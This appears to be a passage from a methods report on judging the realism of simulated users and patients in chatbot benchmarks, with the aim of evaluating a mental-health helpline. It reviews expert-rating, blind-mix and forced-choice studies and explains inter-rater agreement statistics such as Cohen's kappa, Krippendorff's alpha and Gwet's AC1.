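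Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, collected a separate rating for each item. Their framework, SIM-VAIL, tests how chatbots treat vulnerable people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 30 kinds of user, such as someone with paranoid beliefs who wants the chatbot to confirm them, and held 810 conversations with nine chatbots.

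The judges were 27 doctors from Britain and the United States, whose medical licences the researchers checked. They rated 375 exchanges, each made up of one message from the simulated user and the chatbot's reply. Some exchanges went to two or three doctors, which brought the total to 488 ratings. For the user's message, the doctors judged whether they could imagine a real person saying it to a chatbot. Every point on the scale had a label:

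| Rating | Label | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reads as genuine | 44% |
| 4 | Broadly plausible | 36% |
| 2 or 3 | Many aspects feel implausible, or a mix of realistic and artificial | About 19% |
| 1 | Clearly artificial | 1% |

The average was 4.15. This is much better evidence than the AnnoMI survey because there were more judges, the labels gave the numbers a shared meaning, and each score applies to a particular message.

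The doctors were only partly blinded. They knew from the instructions that a language model had written the user's messages, but they did not know what kind of user it was playing, which chatbot had replied or how an automated judge had scored the reply. They were asked to consider whether a message would seem obviously fake if they had not known that a model wrote it. That knowledge is difficult to set aside, and it could lead one doctor to look harder for faults and another to be generous because the message is good for a machine.

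The wording was also a version of "could this occur?", so the result supports the claim that most of the messages are believable individually, but does not show that they are typical of what distressed people send to chatbots.

The doctors saw one message without the earlier conversation, so they could not notice when a user kept making the same point. The clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues read whole conversations and complained about repetition. This difference may help to explain why SIM-VAIL's average is so much higher than the clinicians' 2.89 for communication, but the two studies also used different judges, questions and sets of models to play the users. Whole dialogues are the better choice for the helpline, since a chatbot may have to piece together hints from several messages.

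Weilnhammer and colleagues report how well the doctors agreed about the safety of the chatbots' replies, but not about the realism of the messages. For safety, based on 104 exchanges that at least two doctors rated, the correlation between two doctors' ratings was 0.41. A stricter measure, the intraclass correlation, was 0.31, where 1 means complete agreement. If the doctors were equally inconsistent about realism, one doctor's rating of one message would be unreliable, although an average over hundreds of ratings could still be fairly stable. The ratings would then be a poor guide to which messages to rewrite, because 270 of the 375 messages were rated by only one doctor each.

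The average also does not describe all of SIM-VAIL. The researchers chose similar numbers of exchanges from each of the ten score levels to test their automated safety scores, so messages that led to very harmful replies may make up a different share of the sample than of the 810 conversations.

### When experts are unsure what "realistic" means

Experts can find it confusing to be asked whether a dialogue is plausible. *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that counsellors use to build simulated patients for trainees to practise on. A counsellor chats with a patient played by GPT-4 and comments on its replies, and the tool turns the comments into rules for the patient to follow. Six counsellors from an online support service tried an early version. They found the tool easy to use, but were unsure how to make a "realistic" patient for an imagined scenario. They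 had met many kinds of people who responded in different ways, all of them realistic.

The rules that 25 experts wrote in the main study show how much experts' ideas of a patient can differ. Fourteen of the 25 patients had rules to keep their answers short and not share too much, while nine had rules to be less aware of their feelings and more disorganised. Twelve had rules to seek solutions actively, and three had rules to share their feelings without looking for solutions. Each rule could be true of some clients, so a judge who rejects a dialogue because "callers don't ask for advice" may be describing only the callers they have dealt with.

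Louie and colleagues asked each counsellor to recreate a challenging case from their own past, so the counsellor could judge realism by comparing the simulated patient with the person they remembered. In the main study, each counsellor talked to two versions of the patient, one based only on a written scenario and one that also followed the counsellor's rules. On a seven-point scale, the counsellors gave the first version 4.80 for resemblance to the past case and the second 5.56.

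However, they knew which version followed their own rules and may have favoured it. Louie and colleagues therefore had five of the counsellors compare transcripts of all 25 pairs without being told which version was which. These judges could not consult another counsellor's memory, so they instead rated how closely the patients behaved like typical clients. The rules raised the average from 4.91 to 5.40. This improvement was smaller, but that could be because either the judges or the question had changed.

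The five judges hardly agreed about how much the rules had improved the resemblance. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.076, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Louie and colleagues found that judges who disagreed had often noticed the same behaviour but valued it differently. In one pair, two judges both noticed that the patient without rules resolved its problems too quickly, but one still preferred it because the patient with rules sounded formulaic and robotic.

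The charity could adapt this remedy by asking each counsellor to think of the most similar call they have taken and rate how closely the written caller behaves like the real one. The form should also include the answer "I have never had a call like this". If all five counsellors choose it for a dialogue, the charity should investigate, because the dialogue may depict a case that is rare or never happens. Counsellors may remember dramatic calls better than ordinary ones, which would bias their ratings. The method is also unproven for the calls the charity cares about most, because Louie and colleagues told their counsellors to avoid cases involving self-harm or suicide.

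*SimAI* (2026) also had judges draw on their own expertise. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each wrote a patient profile for a condition they said they knew how to treat. They then interviewed four simulated versions of that patient for 15 minutes each, without knowing which system was which. The study's own system scored 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity and 4.47 for resemblance. These scores are high, but the judges did not interview a real patient in the same way, so we don't know what a real person would have scored.

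### What experts notice

The experts' comments can be more useful than their scores. In *PSI-Bench* (2026), mental-health professionals reviewed simulated patients with depression. They said the less realistic conversations were too polished and well organised, and that the patients suggested coping strategies too early, when a real patient might still feel overwhelmed. Most of these conversations came from the simulators that the benchmark had ranked highest.

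Other comments depend even more on clinical knowledge. In *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025), one expert objected that a severely depressed patient talked too much. Counsellors in the study by Louie and colleagues pointed out that patients show hopelessness in how they speak instead of announcing it, and that getting them to open up can be like "pulling teeth".

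This kind of check is best at catching impossible or unlikely content. A counsellor would notice a caller who describes a service that closed years ago, or one who recites the symptoms of depression in the order a diagnostic manual lists them. The charity should therefore ask for a reason with every low score and pass those reasons to the writers.

Experts can also check the labels in the same session. Bentley and colleagues had their clinicians judge each simulated user's suicide risk from the conversation alone. Their ratings matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, and nearly all the mismatches were lower than intended. How openly the user disclosed that risk matched the design only 36.5% of the time. A helpline dialogue could be plausible and still be a bad test item if the caller who is supposed to be in danger doesn't seem to be.

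The cost is modest. SIM-VAIL paid doctors $65 per session, or about $2,000 for 31 sessions, which typically lasted 22 minutes each. A charity that has not yet launched its chatbot could ask its telephone counsellors to do the same check, although they would know more about how people talk to a person than about how people type to a machine.

Experts can also share a mistaken picture of callers. If counsellors are trained to expect hints before a disclosure, they may write callers who hint first and approve their colleagues' dialogues because those callers do the same. The benchmark would then lack callers who state their plan in the first message, and the ratings would not show that they were missing.

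The ratings are also hard to interpret without ratings of real conversations for comparison. Suppose the counsellors give the written dialogues an average of 4.1. If the same judges would give real conversations 4.8, the written dialogues are less convincing than real ones. But real conversations might score only 3.6, because real callers leave sentences unfinished and log off without explanation, and then the written dialogues may be too tidy.

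## Comparing benchmark dialogues with real ones directly

One way to compare ratings of real and written dialogues is a blind mix, in which judges see both without knowing which is which. Researchers used this design well before today's language models, for instance in a 2008 study of tutoring dialogues. The other main design is a forced choice, in which a judge sees one real and one written dialogue and has to pick the real one.

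Both designs need a reference set of real conversations and judges who are allowed to read them. Some of the helpline's counsellors may already review logs as part of their job, so the charity could run either test without sharing any data externally.

### Setting up a blind mix

Suppose the charity wants to test 40 of its written dialogues, 20 of them with a caller at risk of suicide, by mixing them with 40 logs. For each written dialogue, it should choose a log on a similar subject, with the same level of risk and about the same number of messages. If it chose logs at random, few would involve a suicide risk, and judges would soon notice that a caller in danger usually meant a written dialogue.

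The quickest way to find 20 at-risk logs is to look at conversations in which the chatbot raised an alarm, but that leaves out callers whose hints the chatbot missed. Those callers matter most to a benchmark for detecting risk. Reading a random sample of logs avoids this problem, but staff would have to read about 1,000 to find 20.

Matching also hides any difference in the features being matched. If written dialogues usually run to 30 messages and real ones to 8, the matched logs will be unusually long, and the judges will have no reason to object to the length. The charity should compare message counts across the full sets and report the difference separately.

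Next, the charity removes clues that come from software and record-keeping. Logs may contain timestamps, disconnection notices, or a marker such as "[NAME]" where staff removed personal details. Dialogues from a word processor may have curly quotation marks. Staff should put both sets into one plain layout and replace the invented names with the same marker. They should leave typing errors and abandoned sentences alone, because these are part of the writing that the judges are assessing.

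Each judge then sees the 80 dialogues in a different random order, so that tiredness does not always affect the same ones. Nobody should judge a dialogue they wrote or a conversation they handled, since they might recognise it. Judges can rate each dialogue's realism from 1 to 5, which shows how large the gap is between real and written dialogues. Alternatively, they can label each one real or written, which gives the discrimination accuracy, the share of labels that are correct.

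### Setting up a forced choice

A forced-choice test can use the same matched pairs. A program puts the real dialogue on the left or the right at random, and the judge picks the dialogue that seems real. If five counsellors judge 40 pairs each and get 130 of the 200 right, their accuracy is 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The main advantage is that it matters less whether a judge tends to find nearly everything convincing or to be suspicious of everything. Those tendencies shift answers in a blind mix, but in a forced choice, a judge who finds both dialogues convincing still has to pick one. Small differences are also easier to notice side by side.

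However, the result does not show how serious the difference is. Judges might pick the real caller 95% of the time because the written callers use semicolons, even if they would rate both dialogues completely plausible.

Some studies let judges say they cannot tell, which makes the result harder to summarise. Zhang and Balog (2020), in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation*, compared real and simulated users of three film-recommendation chatbots. Three crowd workers saw each pair of dialogues, in random order, and had to explain their choice. With the most convincing simulator, they picked out the human 93 times, mistook the simulator for the human 81 times and declared a tie 51 times. Accuracy is 41% if ties count as failures and 53% if they are left out. Researchers should therefore decide how to count ties before they collect any answers.

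### Customer calls in NatCS

Gung, Moeng and colleagues (2023), in *NATCS*, used real calls as a reference point for their ratings. They wanted a public collection of conversations that resembled phone calls between customers and human agents. They read 10 transcripts from one company's call centre and listed things that happened in them, such as small talk, forgotten details and customers changing their minds. They then set the minimum share of dialogues in which each had to appear, such as 60% for small talk and 5% for open frustration.

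They collected the dialogues in two ways. In one, pairs of people acted out a scenario as customer and agent, and the recordings were transcribed. In the other, which was cheaper, one person wrote both sides as if they had been spoken, adding hesitations, interruptions and rambling. The participants were language consultants from an outside firm, not customer-service staff, so the dialogues are not expert-written in that sense.

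Six dialogue researchers each rated 50 excerpts on a scale of 1 to 5. The excerpts came from the new dialogues, real calls to five retail and financial call centres, and two older collections, MultiDoGO and SGD. MultiDoGO contains written customer-service conversations. For SGD, a program planned each conversation and people reworded its lines. The real calls were much longer than the older dialogues, so each excerpt contained only five turns, starting where the customer made a request.

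| Source of excerpt | Realism | Seems spoken | Customer is concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDoGO | 2.85 | 3.18 | 4.21 |
| SGD | 3.36 | 3.18 | 4.66 |
| NatCS, written by one person | 4.06 | 4.17 | 3.88 |
| NatCS, acted by two people | 4.34 | 4.53 | 3.58 |
| Real calls | 4.71 | 4.95 | 2.87 |

Real calls scored 4.71 out of 5 for realism, so the other dialogues should be compared with that score rather than with 5. The new acted dialogues scored 4.34, which is 0.37 lower than real calls. SGD scored 1.35 lower than real calls and MultiDoGO 1.86 lower, so the new dialogues were a large improvement on both.

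The gap between acted and real calls was still statistically significant, and Gung and colleagues conclude that experts could tell the two apart. They base this on a difference in average ratings and did not ask the experts to label excerpts as real or acted. The two kinds of NatCS dialogue did not differ significantly in realism, so the ratings do not show whether acting out the calls was worth the extra cost.

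Real customers differed most from invented ones in how much they said, giving more unnecessary detail than the customers in any other source. This seems to contradict *RealSWE*, in which real requests to coding assistants contained much less information than benchmark problems. The results probably differ because the customers were talking to a person, while the programmers were typing to a machine. The charity should therefore compare its dialogues with logs of typed conversations, because even accurate dialogues might look too brief next to transcripts from a telephone helpline.

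The realism question covered whether the conversation could have taken place, whether the request was silly, and whether the agent was professional, so a real call with a rude agent could lose points. Short excerpts also cannot show problems that develop slowly, such as a customer who calms down too easily.

The researchers may have had other clues. Personal details had already been removed from the call centres' transcripts. Gung and colleagues made the same changes to the other collections when they measured vocabulary, but do not report doing so for the rated excerpts. Dialogue researchers might also recognise the style of MultiDoGO or SGD, which are well known in their field.

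### Simulated counselling clients

A control group of real dialogues can also change how good the best-scoring system looks. In *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) built simulated clients for training and testing counsellors. Their system tracks how ready the client is to change a habit such as drinking. They compared it with two simpler methods that give a language model a description of the client and let it improvise.

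The test covered six clients, each with one supposedly real session and three simulated ones. Three experts rated the realism of each session, for 72 ratings in total. The new system averaged 3.16 out of 5, ahead of the other two at 2.50 and 2.38, while the real sessions averaged 4.72. Including the real sessions made it possible to measure how far the simulators fell short, as well as which one was best. The new system closed less than a third of the gap between the better of its rivals and the real sessions.

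The raters were four of the paper's co-authors. Three had postgraduate degrees in counselling and one was a psychology student in the final years of a degree. They knew the subject, but they also had an interest in the new system doing well. That interest could have widened its lead over the other simulators, but it does not explain why the real sessions beat the new system.

The simulated sessions were also easy to recognise because they all began with the counsellor asking how the client was and the client replying "I am good. What about you?" A language model played the counsellor too, so a stilted counsellor may have made the client seem less real. The greeting would have been simple to replace, but fixing the counsellor problem would require human counsellors to interview the simulated clients.

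The bigger problem is that the supposedly real sessions were performed by actors, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The sessions came from AnnoMI, the collection of demonstration videos. The score of 4.72 is therefore for acted clients, and nobody knows what genuine clients would have scored with the same raters.

### TRACER and simulated customers

In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran a forced-choice test with deployment data from a mobile app on which people ask businesses about things like healthcare or cars. An automated agent answers for the business and tries to get the person's contact details. This setting is closer to the helpline than a call centre is, because the users were typing to a machine.

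The researchers drew 500 sessions at random from their test set. Judges saw a short profile of the user and two dialogues, one from the real user and one from a simulated user with the same profile. The simulated user began with the same opening message and talked to the same assistant the company used online. This kept the subject similar and prevented the assistant's style from revealing which dialogue was real.

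Judges picked out the real user in more than 98% of pairs when the other user was a general-purpose language model. Their accuracy fell to 61.8% against a simulator trained to imitate real users' messages. It fell to 49.5%, about chance, after a second stage of training rewarded the simulator for following the course of real conversations. The strength of this evidence depends on the judges and the number of judgments, although these judges had at least shown that they could spot a poor simulation.

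A forced choice can miss differences in how often users do something. After only the first stage of training, the simulator misled judges in 38% of pairs, but it gave out contact details in only about 12% of conversations, compared with 51% for real users. Many real users refuse, so a refusal in one dialogue looks normal, and the excess becomes obvious only when refusals are counted across the whole set. After the second stage, the simulator gave its details in about 50% of conversations.

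Some dialogues contained system messages indicating that the user had gone quiet or left, and the judges were also told not to treat these as signs of a simulated user. Using one standard format for these messages in both dialogues is safer, because a judge who has noticed a formatting clue may be unable to ignore it.

### Below-chance accuracy and the virtual patients

When judges are given an unlabeled mix of real and artificial dialogues, they can seem to do worse than guessing. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played patients with breathing problems. Fifty psychology undergraduates judged 20 short exchanges between a doctor and a patient. Ten of the patients were human, and ten were GPT-4o answering the same questions. Half of the students received a written hint about how a computer's answers tend to differ from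 a person's.

On average, the students correctly identified GPT-4o 42% of the time. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues note that this is below chance and say it meets the classical criterion for passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human. But the students correctly identified the human patients 81% of the time. A tendency to answer "human" when unsure could explain both figures.

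A student who answered "human" 20 times would get every GPT-4o item wrong and every human item right, for an overall accuracy of 50%. That student's score of zero on the GPT-4o items would say nothing about how convincing they were. The useful comparison is how often students called each kind of patient human:

| Group | Human patients called human | GPT-4o patients called human | Overall accuracy |
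|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 78% | 68% | 55% |
| Hint | 85% | 48% | 68% |

Students without the hint called most patients human, but they did so 10 percentage points more often when the patient was human than when it was GPT-4o. With the hint, the difference grew to 36 points, so people who knew what to look for could distinguish GPT-4o's answers from a human's. The hint said that computers are more formal, use fewer fillers such as "um" and repeat fewer words. It also said that their answers are sometimes longer, but this didn't help much because GPT-4o used fewer words than the humans across the study's 44 conversations.

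In a forced choice, accuracy well below 50% would instead mean that judges noticed a difference but misread it, perhaps because the written dialogue matched their idea of a patient better than the real one did. A tendency to answer "human" cannot cause this result, because every pair contains one human.

The patients whom the paper's abstract describes as real were resident doctors playing patients in practice interviews with senior medical students. The test therefore measured whether undergraduates could tell GPT-4o from a doctor acting as a patient. A doctor knows which symptoms matter and may describe them more neatly than someone who is frightened and short of breath. If so, the comparison made GPT-4o's task easier.

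### What the studies treated as real

In most of these studies, "real" meant only that a human had supplied the words:

| Study | Dialogues under test | Conversations treated as real |
|---|---|---|
| Gung and colleagues | Customer calls, acted or written by language consultants | Calls to five call centres |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulated customers | Chats between an app's users and an automated agent |
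| Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues | GPT-4o as a patient | Doctors playing patients |
| Yang and colleagues | Simulated counselling clients | Actors in demonstration videos |
| *PSI-Bench* | Simulated patients with depression | Acted and crowdsourced conversations |
| Zhang and Balog | Simulated users of film chatbots | Crowd workers, paid $1.50 per conversation |

Only the first two had deployment data. The other four can show whether a simulator resembles a person playing a part, which is a useful first test but doesn't establish that it resembles a real user. People who act out a need behave differently from people who have it, as the Let's Go bus line showed, so a simulator could match the actors well and still miss real users' behavior that the actors didn't reproduce.

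This kind of reference set would be especially misleading for expert-written dialogues. If the charity compared its counsellors' dialogues with role-plays by other counsellors, both sets might contain callers who explain themselves clearly and accept help quickly. Judges would then struggle to tell the two sets apart because the same kind of person had invented both.

### Which clues judges use

Judges in these studies mostly noticed that simulated people were too tidy and too helpful. Chen and colleagues asked their judges to tick reasons from a list. For three simulators without special training, the judges ticked a lack of human imperfections, such as typos and fillers, in 94% to 99% of cases, too much information at once in 78% to 87%, and too much cooperation in 81% to 86%. The fully trained simulator made mistakes and held back details, so the first two figures fell to 3% and 1%, but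 judges still ticked too much cooperation in 27% of cases.

The judges' instructions listed typos, fillers and piecemeal answers as signs of a human, so the reasons they gave partly reflect what they were told to look for. The list also included abrupt or mismatched emotion, but the judges almost never ticked it.

In *PSI-Bench*, 20 mental-health professionals compared simulated patients with depression and gave similar reasons in their own words. Besides objecting to polish, they said that the less convincing patients had too much insight into themselves and described their feelings too well, which is rare early in treatment. The convincing ones wrote shorter, simpler messages, hesitated and corrected themselves. These hesitant conversations came mostly from the simulators the benchmark ranked highest.

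The simulated patients also wrote longer messages, averaging between 64 and 319 words, compared with 18 for patients in the reference conversations. The professionals could see this difference because each comparison included a reference conversation for the same patient profile. But they were choosing the more realistic of two simulations, so the study does not measure how often they would have mistaken a simulated patient for a human.

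The crowd workers in the study by Zhang and Balog often had only a general impression. The researchers sorted their explanations by type:

| Reason for the choice | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| Sounds realistic or human | 41% |
| Understands the chatbot and answers sensibly | 23% |
| Gets involved in the conversation | 19% |
| Grammar, spelling or typos | 7% |
| Shows emotion | 6% |
| Length | 4% |

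These figures show what the workers mentioned, not whether it led them to the right answer. One worker took a misspelling of "Anna Karenina" as a sign that the user was human, which is risky because the researchers had deliberately put typos into some of the simulator's sentences.

Conversation length deserved more attention, since simply counting turns would have revealed a difference between the simulator and people. The most convincing simulator stopped as soon as it found a film it liked, while people tended to keep exploring. With one of the three chatbots, its conversations averaged about 11 turns, compared with 20 for humans. Yet with that chatbot, workers mistook the simulator for the human more often than they got it right, by 32 judgments to 25.

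Judges' reasons can tell writers what to fix, but writers can also use them to pass the test without making the dialogues much better. If counsellors learn that judges look for typos, they can quickly add some, but their scripted callers may still reveal a plan too early or agree to every suggestion. The charity should pass on comments about behaviour first, and check any change in spelling against how real callers type.

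### Choosing the judges

For the helpline, the main candidates are counsellors and people who have used the chatbot. These users do not share the training of the counsellors who wrote the dialogues, but each knows only their own experience. The charity would need their consent and would have to offer support in case the material distressed them. It would also need permission to show them other users' logs.

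Crowd workers cost less and have no stake in the result. They can judge whether someone sounds natural when asking for a film, but they may not know that a depressed patient rarely describes feelings fluently. The studies do not show which group judges best. They used different dialogues as well as different judges, so the 98% accuracy of Chen and colleagues' trained annotators cannot be compared with the undergraduates' 55%. The charity could compare judges itself by giving the same pairs to counsellors and former callers.

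All judges should practise before the test. The hint in the virtual-patient study raised accuracy by 13 points, so a test with unprepared judges can make dialogues look more realistic than they are. A good way to prepare judges is to show them pairs that will not appear in the test and tell them the right answer after each one. They then learn from real callers instead of relying on a list of typical signs, which is limited to what its author thought of.

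More than one person should also judge each pair. The professionals in *PSI-Bench* worked in groups of five and agreed only moderately. Their majority choices were more consistent, matching the benchmark's ranking in 92% of the pairs that were not tied, although the researchers had made this easier by choosing simulators at least four places apart in that ranking.

Language models can judge thousands of dialogues at little cost. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to assess how much simulated users sound like real people in 795 conversations from four public datasets. The assistant's replies follow the original conversation, so the simulated user and the real one face the same situation. The judge scores only the user's side, and one measure is an automated version of the pairwise comparison.

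The benchmark also runs the judge on pairs of human texts and pairs of simulated texts. These controls serve the same purpose as the real calls in NatCS. If the judge gives human text only 0.7 out of 1, then 0.65 is a good score for a simulated user. The controls can also show whether the judge rates a text higher simply because it comes first.

They do not make different models agree. Hathidara and colleagues found that scores depended on which model was judging, and that simulators with similar scores sometimes swapped ranks when the judge changed. Some simulators also scored well with the judge even though their vocabulary was not varied to the same degree as real users'. *PSI-Bench* cites an earlier study of simulated patients in which a model's ratings tended in the opposite direction from experts' ratings.

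The charity could still use a model to screen early drafts, provided that the model runs on the charity's own computers so that no log leaves the building. The charity should first test the model on pairs that counsellors have already judged. If the model usually picks the real caller when the counsellors do, it can help find weak dialogues before the counsellors spend time on them. Otherwise, its scores can't be used to predict what the counsellors would think.

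## Measuring agreement between judges

When two or more judges see the same dialogues, researchers can check whether the answers reflect the text or each judge's own habits. Researchers report how often the answers match, usually adjusted for matches expected by chance.

Researchers make this adjustment in several ways, and the same set of answers can score below zero on one common statistic and 0.89 on another.

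### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of dialogues on which two judges give the same answer. Suppose two counsellors label 100 dialogues from a blind mix as real or written. They both call 45 real and another 45 written. They disagree on the other ten, and each counsellor calls five of those real. Their percent agreement is 90%.

Some of those matches could be luck, since two people tossing coins would match on about 50 dialogues. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

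kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, here 0.90. Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each answer. Both counsellors say "real" half the time, so by chance they would both say "real" on 25% of dialogues and both say "written" on another 25%, which makes Pe 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

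*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that Pe is based on a model of how the judges would have answered if they had no real agreement. Other statistics use other models, so they can give different results for the same answers.

Kappa is often translated into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. A kappa of 0.5 might be good enough for estimating the average realism of a large set of dialogues, but too low for deciding which ones to delete.

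### Statistics for ratings and larger groups

Cohen's kappa suits two judges who label every dialogue. Studies with rating scales, more judges or missing answers need something else. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, surveys the options for language research, and these are the ones that realism studies are most likely to use:

| Statistic | Basis for chance agreement | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
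| Percent agreement | None | As a raw figure beside any of the others |
| Cohen's kappa | Each judge's own answer rates | The same two judges label every dialogue |
| Weighted kappa | Each judge's own answer rates | Two judges use an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 |
| Fleiss' kappa | All judges' answers pooled | Every dialogue has the same number of judges |
| Krippendorff's alpha | All judges' answers pooled | Some answers are missing, or the data are ratings |
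| Free-marginal kappa | Every answer equally likely | Judges may use each answer as often as they like |
| Gwet's AC1 | Pooled answers, with a lower chance level when one answer dominates | One answer is much more common than the others |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale of 1 to 5, ordinary kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. With linear weights, a 4 and a 5 earn three-quarters of the credit for a match, and a 1 and a 5 earn none. Quadratic weights give more credit for small differences than linear weights do.

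Fleiss' kappa is based on the share of judge pairs that agree. If four of five counsellors call a dialogue real and one calls it written, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so that dialogue scores 0.60. Po is the average score over all dialogues. If Po is 0.70 and 60% of all answers are "real", Pe is 0.60² + 0.40², or 0.52, and kappa is 0.375. The five counsellors can be different people for each dialogue.

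Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows missing labels, so it would suit the charity if some counsellors skipped dialogues they had helped to write. When two judges label everything, alpha only approximately matches Cohen's kappa, although James calls them equivalent. They differ because alpha pools the two judges' answers, while Cohen's kappa keeps them separate.

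Free-marginal kappa sets Pe at 1 divided by the number of possible answers, which is 0.50 when the choices are "real" and "written". James gives the same formula under the name Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, and the two-answer version appears in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) as prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa.

For AC1 with two possible answers, Pe is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of all answers that are "real". Pe is 0.50 when the answers are evenly divided and falls towards zero as one answer becomes more common. In the example above, where half the answers are "real", Cohen's kappa, free-marginal kappa and AC1 all equal 0.80.

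For numerical ratings, the intraclass correlation can also show how much averaging several judges' ratings improves reliability. In the SIM-VAIL study, the correlation was 0.31 for one doctor's rating of a reply's safety. If the doctors' errors are independent, the standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.69 for the average of five doctors' ratings.

### The tutoring study

Ai and Litman (2008), in *Assessing Dialog System User Simulation Evaluation Measures Using Human Judges*, found an extreme case of this. They worked with a computer tutor that discusses physics problems with students. Twenty college students had each solved five problems with it, producing 100 real dialogues. Ai and Litman then built three simulated students, all of which reused answers that the real students had given:

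- The random student picked any answer from the collection, whatever the tutor had asked.
- The correctness student answered each question correctly as often as real students did on average.
- The cluster student was more likely to get a question right if it had done well on earlier questions about the same topic.

The test used 180 dialogues, 45 from each of the four sources. Thirty college students, all native speakers of American English who had taken a physics course, judged 12 dialogues each, so every dialogue had two judges. They used a five-point scale to rate whether the student in each dialogue was a human or a computer. The judges were encouraged to work quickly and give their first reactions.

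The two judges chose the same point on the scale only 22.8% of the time. Ai and Litman then merged "definitely" with "probably", which left three answers:

| | Second judge: computer | Second judge: cannot tell | Second judge: human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge: computer | 20 | 26 | 20 | 66 |
| First judge: cannot tell | 17 | 11 | 19 | 47 |
| First judge: human | 15 | 20 | 32 | 67 |
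| Total | 52 | 57 | 71 | 180 |

The judges agreed on 20 + 11 + 32 = 63 dialogues, so Po is 63/180, or 0.35. Pe is the sum of each row total times the matching column total, divided by 180², which gives (66 × 52 + 47 × 57 + 67 × 71) / 32,400, or 0.335. Kappa is therefore 0.015 / 0.665, or 0.022, so the judges agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Linear weights raise kappa only to 0.079.

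Every dialogue had a different pair of judges, so calling one "first" and the other "second" is arbitrary. A statistic that pools their answers would fit this design better, but pooling gives 0.018, which makes no practical difference. AC1 is also close to zero, at 0.03, because the judges used the three answers about equally often.

Judges agreed more on narrower questions. When they assessed individual student answers for relevance, clarity and the right amount of information, kappa was between 0.37 and 0.41. These questions were not directly about realism, but the charity could try asking judges whether each message fits what came before it.

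Ai and Litman report that the judges were right 39.4% of the time about whether the student was human. This is lower than the 50% expected from tossing a coin because it counts every "cannot tell" as wrong, and 104 of the 360 answers were "cannot tell". Accuracy is 55% if those answers are left out and 68% if they are counted as right.

Because three-quarters of the dialogues were simulated, 50% is the wrong baseline for all of these figures. A judge who always answered "computer" would have been right 75% of the time. If the judges had answered at the same overall rates without reading the dialogues, they would have been right about 34% of the time, so 39.4% is slightly better than guessing.

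The pooled answers are more informative:

| Source | "Human" | "Cannot tell" | "Computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real student | 48.9% | 28.9% | 22.2% |
| Cluster student | 43.3% | 31.1% | 25.6% |
| Correctness student | 41.1% | 26.7% | 32.2% |
| Random student | 20.0% | 28.9% | 51.1% |

Ai and Litman had predicted this order, and it holds whether the sources are ranked by "human" or "computer" answers. The order was the same when judges said whether they would want the student as a partner. It was nearly the same for the quality of the tutoring dialogue, where the cluster and correctness students swapped places in one of the two rankings.

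A ranking like this can occur with a kappa near zero because kappa measures agreement on individual dialogues, while the percentage for each source averages 90 answers. If the judges' answers had depended only on the source, at the rates in the table, two judges would have matched on about 36% of dialogues, and kappa would have been only 0.04 despite the large differences between sources.

Only the random student's last place in the ranking is statistically supported, however. It scored significantly worse than each of the others, but the real, cluster and correctness students did not differ significantly on whether they were human. With the random student last, the other three would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

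A result like this would let the charity draw conclusions about the counsellors' dialogues as a group, such as that judges call them real less often than they do logs. It would not justify deleting a particular dialogue because one judge disliked it.

### When almost every answer is "real"

Suppose the two counsellors judge another 100 dialogues, and this time nearly all of them seem convincing. They both say "real" on 90. On the other ten they split as before, each saying "written" on five that the other calls real. Agreement is still 90%, but the statistics no longer match:

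| Statistic | Answers evenly divided | Almost all answers "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Free-marginal kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Each counsellor now says "real" 95 times. Under Cohen's kappa, the agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, slightly more than the 90% observed. Chance agreement is still 50% under free-marginal kappa, but it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% under AC1. For the same answers, Cohen's kappa is therefore negative, while on the Landis and Koch scale free-marginal kappa indicates substantial agreement and AC1 almost perfect agreement.

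This is the prevalence problem, often called the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example from medicine. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had assigned treatments to individuals or to communities, and nearly every answer was "individuals". All three gave the same answer for 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88.

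If one judge gives the same answer every time, kappa is zero. A counsellor who calls all 100 dialogues real will agree with a colleague who calls 95 real on 95 of them, which is also the number expected by chance. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of public complaints about AI, found kappas of 0.000 for this reason, and also reports percent agreement and AC1.

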